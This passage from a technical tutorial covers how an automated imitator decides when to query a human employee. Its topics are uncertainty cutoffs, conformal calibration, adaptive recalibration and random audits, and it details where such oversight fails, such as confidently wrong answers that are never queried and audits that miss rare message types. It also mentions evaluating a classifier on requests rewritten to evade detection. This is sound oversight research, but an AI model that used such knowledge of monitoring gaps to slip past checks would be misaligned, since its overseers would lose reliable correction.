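Suppose 1,000 newsletters have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, only because the employee treats newsletters inconsistently. Another 200 emails are complaints with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and the imitator is wrong about 40 of them. With a cutoff of 0.3, the employee gets 1,200 queries, four times her limit. The office raises the cutoff to 0.6, and she gets 250. All 250 concern newsletters, so all 40 errors on complaints go out to clients, even though the cutoff looks well chosen because the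 number of queries is within her limit.

The office should therefore check which queries a higher cutoff would remove. Here, instead of raising the cutoff, it should subtract the aleatoric part from the newsletter scores or exempt newsletters from the trigger. Either change leaves 200 queries, all about complaints.

Attempts to fix overconfidence can also inflate uncertainty scores. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a branch of a language model with a reward for disagreeing with its parent. Disagreement rose to 2.3–2.7 times its previous level, but the average ensemble member got worse, which cancelled 93–106 percent of the added disagreement's benefit to the ensemble. Jiménez and colleagues found that some Bayesian methods gave higher uncertainty estimates when data were scarce, but mainly because the networks had failed to learn the curve. An office comparing two imitators shouldn't prefer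 one merely because its uncertainty estimates are higher.

### Confident errors go unqueried

Querying tends to correct uncertainty scores that are too high, because the answers reduce the uncertainty, but it doesn't correct scores that are too low, because the imitator never asks.

Suppose the office receives 100 letters from suppliers and 100 from lawyers each month, and the imitator would answer 30 percent of each group wrongly. It estimates its error probability at 30 percent for suppliers and 1 percent for lawyers, and it queries the employee when the estimate is above 2 percent. In the first month, the employee answers all 100 supplier letters, so suppliers get no wrong replies and the imitator learns from her answers. The imitator answers the lawyers itself and sends them 30 wrong replies. After a year, it may handle suppliers almost perfectly, but it will have sent lawyers 360 wrong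 replies and learned nothing about how to answer them.

The office's records would show steady improvement. The employee might overrule 30 percent of the drafts she saw in the first month and 5 percent in the sixth, but those figures would cover only suppliers. The query log would look the same whether the imitator was right about lawyers or confidently wrong about them.

More training on the same log doesn't help either. A trigger trained on the drafts she overruled, as the previous section suggested, learns to predict her disagreement only from the messages she saw. If an earlier trigger selected all of those messages, the new one misses the same kinds of errors. HG-DAgger avoided this because a person watched the whole drive, and the office can avoid it by having her read every draft for the first few weeks. That catches existing errors, but not those that appear later, when the imitator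 mistakes a new kind of letter for an old one.

When the score is wrong, the correction has to come from another source. A client may complain, but usually only after the damage is done. Audit queries catch blind spots that nobody suspected, and how often they do depends on how common the affected messages are. For known dangers, the office can require a query regardless of the score. Sending her every lawyer's letter would use 100 of her 300 monthly answers and prevent all 30 errors from the first day.

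## Calibrating and auditing the cutoff on the demonstrator's answers

The employee's answers are evidence about the imitator that doesn't come from the imitator's own uncertainty estimate. An office can use them to set the cutoff, adjust it as errors turn up, and check the messages that the imitator handles without asking.

### Conformal calibration with 200 cases

Conformal calibration turns any score into a rule with a stated error rate. The version below follows *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), with a target error rate of 5 percent.

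1. The office sets aside 200 messages that played no part in training the imitator, and the employee answers all of them.
2. For each message, the office computes 1 minus the probability that the imitator gave to her answer. A score near 1 means that her answer was a surprise.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 191st smallest. The position is 201 × 0.95, rounded up.
4. For a new message, the imitator lists every action whose score would be no higher than that value.
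5. If the list contains exactly one action, the imitator takes it. Otherwise it queries.

Suppose the 191st score is 0.8. The list then includes every action to which the imitator assigns a probability of at least 0.2. If "send" has probability 0.9 and "hold" has 0.1, the list contains only "send", and the reply goes out. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the list contains both, and the employee decides.

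If the 201 messages are interchangeable, the score of her answer to the new message is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. Ten of those places lie above the 191st calibration score, so the chance that her answer is missing from the list is 10/201, just under 5 percent.

None of this requires the posterior to be right. If the imitator is overconfident, its surprises have higher scores, and the 191st might be 0.97. The imitator then acts by itself only when it gives one action a probability above 97 percent, so a bad posterior leads to more queries.

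The 5 percent is a share of all messages, so if the imitator asks about half of them, up to 10 percent of its unassisted choices can be wrong. The rate is also an average over the possible sets of 200 messages. For any one set, the true rate usually lies between 2.5 and 8 percent, and using 2,000 messages would narrow this range to between 4 and 6 percent. The rate can also vary by type of message, and could be zero for invoices and 30 percent for lawyers' letters.

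The earlier method, which sets c from the scores of overruled drafts, can also give a stated rate of missed errors. If c is the tenth smallest of 200 such scores and the imitator asks whenever a score is at or above c, it will fail to ask about a new error with probability 10/201. But if the imitator makes 119 errors in 10,000 messages, as in the earlier example, the demonstrator has to read about 17,000 drafts to find 200 errors.

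### When the imitator changes its own inputs

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 201 messages is equally likely. This assumption fails if tax letters arrive only in April, or if the calibration answers come only from queried messages, which have higher uncertainty scores than the rest.

An imitator's own actions can also violate it. Suppose the employee always acknowledged complaints on the same day, and the imitator holds one for a week. The client then writes a second, angrier letter, unlike any of the calibration messages.

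*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this problem by calibrating on whole sequences of decisions, scoring each sequence by its worst decision. If the office calibrated on 200 exchanges of twenty messages each, a cutoff at the 191st score, counting from the best, would cover all twenty messages of a new exchange with 95 percent probability. Calibrating on single messages for a 5 percent error rate would leave a 64 percent chance of at least one error per exchange, if errors are independent.

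Their robots made two or three such decisions per task. With 80 calibration sequences, the method reached its 85 percent target in simulation and on a real arm. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene on 6 percent of steps, compared with 10 percent for HG-DAgger and 16 percent for EnsembleDAgger. However, Yuan and colleagues built the calibration sequences by carrying out the correct action at every decision. The later inputs therefore all follow correct decisions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that has already made a mistake.

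In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) test the complete system, including the consequences of its mistakes. They run the robot with a candidate cutoff on many independent tasks and count the failures. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, 200 tasks would produce about ten failures, and would produce four or fewer only 2.6 percent of the time. Seeing four or fewer is good evidence that the rate is below 5 percent. If the designer tries ten cutoffs, one of them could pass by luck, so each must pass a test ten times as strict, with at most two failures. Among the cutoffs that pass, they pick the one with the fewest queries.

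In simulation, with three robot models and four groups of tasks, the success rate met the target in 11 of 12 cases and missed it by about one percentage point in the other. With one of the models, the robot succeeded in 72 percent of tasks on average, compared with 65.5 percent when it asked equally often at random and 62.8 percent when it never asked. Reaching 72 percent required a trained expert program to choose the action on 49 percent of steps.

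An office can't restart 200 correspondences for every cutoff it wants to try. Each cutoff would require 200 new clients, some of whom would receive the bad replies the test is meant to count.

A guarantee over a whole run can also be about false alarms rather than failures. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) calibrates a cutoff that varies over the run so that, with a chosen probability, a new successful run stays below it at every step. This limits how often the system stops a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failing runs it misses.

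### Calibrating the query rate

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* calibrates its cutoff without using expert answers. It scores each situation by its distance to the fifth-nearest situation the expert has labelled. The initial learner runs for a few episodes, and the designer sets the cutoff so that a chosen share of the situations in those episodes score above it. After that, the learner completes each episode by itself, and the expert then labels all the situations above the cutoff in one batch.

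The chosen share is an expected query rate. It does not measure how far the learner diverges from the expert, because the calibration never compares their actions. The actual query rate may differ from the chosen share, because the learner changes during training and successive situations resemble one another. The tests used three simulated control tasks with trained programs as experts. The table gives queries as a share of those made by DAgger, which asks on every step.

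| | Balancing a double pendulum | Pushing a cylinder | Hopping on one leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal query rate | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Queries with the conformal cutoff | 3.4% | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| Queries with ThriftyDAgger | 9.8% | 64.5% | 27.6% |
| Queries with EnsembleDAgger | 10.0% | 54.2% | 86.2% |
| Best reward with the conformal cutoff, as a share of the expert's | 108% | 104% | 102% |

Actual query rates are far below the nominal ones, because the learner meets fewer unfamiliar situations as it improves and its labelled data grow. A designer who took the nominal rate as the share of steps on which the learner will query would set it much too low. In the pushing task, a learner with a nominal rate of 50 percent queried on only 6 to 11 percent of steps, and 16 of 25 runs reached the expert's level, compared with every run at nominal rates of 91 percent and above.

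Compared with ThriftyDAgger, the method did worst at hopping. The hopping expert falls after a few hops, so its data include situations that lead to a fall, and a situation familiar from those data isn't necessarily safe.

The cutoff stays fixed after the first calibration. With regular recalibration, the query rate stayed roughly constant instead of falling, which is also a drawback of the budget percentile rule.

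### Tubes around the expert's path

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the uncertainty score with a region computed from the expert's behaviour. It uses many expert runs to fit an ellipsoid for each moment of the task. Each ellipsoid contains every state that the expert could reach at that moment, with a confidence level of 80 percent in the paper's experiments. The ellipsoids form a tube. The expert takes over when the learner is more than a set fraction of the tube's radius from its centre, and hands back control when the learner is within a smaller fraction.

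The designer therefore still chooses two cutoffs, as in LazyDAgger, but they are fractions of the radius, so the same pair can suit tasks with very different scales. In four simulated tasks, TubeDAgger switched control less often than LazyDAgger and no more often than EnsembleDAgger. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper's two tables of switch counts disagree. For the ant, a four-legged robot, one table lists 187 switches for TubeDAgger and the other lists 10. TubeDAgger's final reward was at least as high as the other methods' in both pendulum tasks, about 4 percent lower for the ant, and 10 to 15 percent lower for a running robot.

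Some choices of cutoff still fail. On the single pendulum, the learner earned the full reward of 1,000 when the expert handed back control at 0.8 of the radius, but only about 511 at 0.9. The tube can also be too narrow, so that the expert does nearly everything, or too wide, so that training stops before the learner performs well.

The method also requires matching the present moment to the corresponding moment in the expert's run. This suits a robot that repeats a motion, but correspondence with a client follows no fixed timetable, so the office would have to find another way to match moments.

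### Moving the cutoff after each error

A single calibration becomes outdated when the messages change. Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the error rate used in step 3 of the calibration after every answer. Let e be the target and eₜ the rate in use for message t. Then

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + g × (e − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the employee's answer was missing from the list and 0 otherwise, and g is a step size. They used g = 0.005. With e = 5 percent, an error lowers eₜ by 0.475 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.025, so nineteen successes cancel one error. A lower eₜ means longer lists and more queries.

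After T messages, the actual share of errors differs from e by at most

(max(e₁, 1 − e₁) + g) / (gT)

Starting from e₁ = 5 percent, the limit is 191/T. That is 1.9 percentage points after a month of 10,000 messages and 0.16 after a year, but 64 points after 300 messages. The limit holds for any sequence of messages, even if clients react to what the imitator does, because eₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When eₜ is below 0, the list contains every action, so no error can occur and eₜ rises. When eₜ is above 1, the list is empty, so every message counts as an error and eₜ falls. Upward and downward moves therefore have to balance, which happens only if about 5 percent of messages count as errors.

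The guarantee covers only this average, so an imitator could get every lawyer's letter wrong and still meet it.

In 2021 tests on stock-market volatility with a target of 90 percent coverage, a fixed rule's coverage strayed far from the target over two-year periods, including the 2008 crisis for one stock. The adaptive rule's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance alone. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extended the method to shifts whose size is unknown and changes over time.

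### When answers come only from queries

Adaptive conformal inference needs the employee's answer to every message. If the office used only her answers to triggered queries, the rule would fail because it would never record an error. The imitator queries only when the list contains both actions, so her answer is always on it. When the list contains one action, the imitator takes it without querying, and nobody sees whether it was wrong. The rule would therefore raise eₜ after every query, and the imitator would ask less and less.

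Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, solved this with random feedback at a known rate. Their algorithm, ConformalDAgger, surrounds each predicted robot action with an interval and adjusts its half-width q:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (g/pₜ) × (errₜ − e)

Here pₜ is the probability that step t gets an answer, and the update applies only when one arrives. Dividing by pₜ is importance weighting again, and it makes the expected change the same as if every step got an answer. For this to work, pₜ must be known and never zero. In the main experiments, the expert gave feedback on a random 20 percent of steps, whether or not the robot asked, so these steps served as audit queries, though they were not called that.

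The proof averages over which steps get answers, so a single run can do worse than the bound. If each step has a 2 percent chance of getting an answer, there is a 13 percent chance that none of the first hundred steps gets one.

In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and after several rounds the expert switched to a different goal. In that round, expert control rose from about 20 to about 60 percent of steps with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30 percent with EnsembleDAgger, so ConformalDAgger learned the new goal faster. When the expert didn't change, the methods performed similarly. Zhao and colleagues then had a real arm wipe a line off a whiteboard. A person first taught it straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for more help after the switch, and the arm made a clearer zigzag after retraining with it than with SafeDAgger or EnsembleDAgger.

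This method addresses the case where an employee changes her mind about familiar messages, which ordinary uncertainty scores don't detect. However, the calibration adjusts only the interval. The robot asks when the interval is wider than a separate cutoff, which the researchers tuned by hand. In the simulated task, they used 0.06. A cutoff of 0.03 made the robot ask on 70 to 80 percent of steps before anything had changed, and cutoffs of 0.18 or more could leave the change undetected.

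#### Choosing the step size for rare answers

Zhao and colleagues also divide by pₜ in the rule of Gibbs and Candès. Suppose the office does this with g = 0.005 and audits 2 percent of the messages that do not set off the trigger. One error found by an audit then counts fifty times and lowers eₜ from 5 percent to about −19 percent. The imitator asks about everything until eₜ is positive again, which takes 750 messages, two and a half times as many as the employee can answer in a month.

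With a step size of 0.0005, the same error lowers eₜ only to 2.6 percent, but the guarantee is weaker. It limits the gap between the actual and target error rates to about 20 percentage points after a month and 1.6 after a year.

#### Acting or asking, never both

In the office, each message gets either an unassisted action or an answer. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, analyse this case directly. Their algorithm has a fixed list of candidate cutoffs. On a random fraction T^(−1/3) of steps it queries, and each answer shows how every candidate would have done on that step. On the other steps it draws a cutoff at random, favouring those with the best estimated record. Let β be the designer's target for the share of steps on which the prediction set contains the right answer, with queries counted as failures. For M candidates, the expected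 share is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

With six candidates and a month of 10,000 messages, the algorithm makes about 464 random queries, and the share can fall 17 percentage points short of β. Over a year it makes about 2,430 queries, or 203 a month, and the shortfall is at most 7.5 points. The employee could answer 203 a month, but she will also have to answer the messages whose prediction sets contain both "send" and "hold".

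Skalse and colleagues prove that varying the query rate with the input doesn't improve the worst case. They assume the inputs are fixed in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover clients who react to the imitator's replies.

The algorithm was tested on a classifier that sorts requests to a language model into one safe category and thirteen kinds of risk. The classifier was 79 percent accurate on ordinary requests and 59 percent accurate on requests rewritten to evade detection. On the rewritten requests, with β at 75 percent and 64 candidates, the sets contained the right category on 72 percent of steps, compared with the theorem's guarantee of about 48 percent. The sets held three of the fourteen categories on average, and the algorithm queried on about 5 percent of steps.

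*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers another kind of partial feedback, in which the learner sees the right answer only if its prediction set contained it. An office would get this kind of feedback if clients confirmed every correct reply and ignored every wrong one.

### Auditing the silent steps

Audits can also measure the miss rate, the share of unassisted choices that are wrong. If the trigger fires on 300 of 10,000 messages, it is silent on 9,700. A random 2 percent of these gives 194 audits. If the employee finds no errors, the office can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 1.5 percent, because a higher rate would produce a clean audit less than one time in twenty:

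(1 − 0.0153)¹⁹⁴ ≈ 0.05

As a rule of thumb, n audits without an error give a limit of 3/n. Errors raise the limit.

| Errors in 194 audits | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Errors a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 149 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 235 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 311 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 518 |

To show that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent, the office needs about 3,000 audits without an error. At 194 audits a month, this takes more than fifteen months, and the imitator and the mix of messages must stay about the same throughout. If one audit finds an error, the office needs about 4,700 audits in total.

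The audits are in addition to the triggered queries. With a limit of 300 answers for both, the office has to raise the cutoff until the trigger fires on only about 100 messages. It could also audit replies after they have gone out, in batches at quiet times. This avoids delays, but the employee can no longer stop a bad reply.

The office has to select messages for audit at random, independently of the score, and should record the probability of each audit. It should also store the imitator's choice before the employee answers, and show her the message without that choice so that she doesn't just approve it.

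A uniform sample of audits can easily miss errors concentrated in a rare kind of message. In the earlier example, the imitator answered 30 of 100 lawyers' letters wrongly each month. About two of the 194 audits would concern lawyers' letters, and the chance of finding at least one of the 30 errors is 45 percent. If the office reserves twenty audits for these letters, the chance rises to 99.9 percent. The office should therefore reserve some audits for each kind of message, with more for those where an error would do the most damage. To estimate the overall miss rate, it should weight each result by the inverse of that message's audit probability.

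Repeating the test every month also gives a bad imitator more chances to pass by luck. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of passing an imitator that is worse than the stated limit, it is fairly likely that at least one test in a year will do so. To keep the chance at 5 percent for the whole year, the office can allow each monthly test one-twelfth of that 5 percent, as Liu and colleagues do for repeated calibrations. Showing a miss rate below 1.5 percent then takes about 360 clean audits a month.

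### Comparing answers when the employee varies

Counting disagreements doesn't work for newsletters, because even a perfect copy of the employee would disagree with her half the time.

The simplest solution is to ask the demonstrator which actions would be acceptable and count an error only if the imitator chose something else. Yuan and colleagues label their calibration cases this way. But an imitator that sent every newsletter would pass this audit, even though she sends only half.

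If the proportions matter, the employee can answer some messages twice, several weeks apart. Let D be the share of messages on which she and the imitator disagree, and E the share on which her own two answers differ. Let I be the share on which two independent choices by the imitator would differ, which the office can calculate from its probabilities. If her two answers are independent, then on average

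D − (E + I)/2 = average of (imitator's probability of sending − hers)²

With two actions, the absolute value of the difference in brackets is the total variation distance for that message. If the imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly on newsletters, D, E and I are all 0.5, so the result is zero.

Comparing D with E alone can mislead. Suppose the demonstrator holds 90 percent of complaints and the imitator holds them all. The imitator disagrees with her on 10 percent, which is less than the 18 percent on which she disagrees with herself, so it looks better than a perfect copy. The formula gives 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, the square of the true distance of 0.1.

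With 100 audited newsletters, D has a standard error of five percentage points, so this method can't reliably detect a distance below about 0.3. Comparing the overall shares of newsletters sent is more sensitive and would reveal a difference of about ten points. But it misses errors that cancel out, such as when the imitator sends the right number of complaint replies but chooses the wrong ones.

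### Rare disasters and whole months

A miss rate of 0.1 percent still means about ten errors a month in 9,700 messages, so a month without any would be extremely unlikely. To check that a disaster happens no more than once in 100,000 messages, the office would need about 300,000 clean audits, which would take about 130 years at the present rate of auditing.

Conformal calibration has the same limit. With 200 cases, it can't guarantee an error rate below 1/201, or about 0.5 percent, unless the imitator always asks. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 requires 99,999 cases. Calibrating on whole sequences extends the guarantee to an exchange of twenty messages, but if the office wants a guarantee for whole months, each month supplies only one case, and it would need at least 19 months of data to guarantee a failure rate of 5 percent.

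For irreparable errors, the office therefore has to rely on other protection, such as a compulsory query for every reply with an attachment.

### Signs that the cutoff should change

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Audits find errors with scores just below c | The cutoff is too high | Lower c |
| Audits find errors with very low scores | The score ranks these messages wrongly | Give them their own cutoff, or always query |
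| The employee overrules almost none of the drafts just above c | The cutoff is too low | Raise c |
| Queries rise from 300 to more than about 350 a month | New kinds of message, or a change in the imitator | Find out which messages are responsible before moving c |
| Her answers to repeated messages change | She has a new policy | Drop the old calibration answers and collect new ones |
| The office retrains the imitator or changes its score | The old scores are no longer comparable | Recalibrate on fresh messages |

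Raising the cutoff c takes more evidence than lowering it. If one error is as bad as fifty queries, the office should raise c only when fewer than 2 percent of the drafts just above it are wrong. Fifty drafts without a correction show only that the error rate is below about 6 percent, and it takes 149 such drafts to show that it is below 2 percent. One serious error just below c is reason enough to lower it for a while, since lowering it by mistake only adds some queries.

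Raising c also stops the imitator from asking about messages that fall between the old and new cutoffs. The office should therefore audit those messages at a much higher rate than the rest, perhaps one in five, until it has enough answers to confirm the change.
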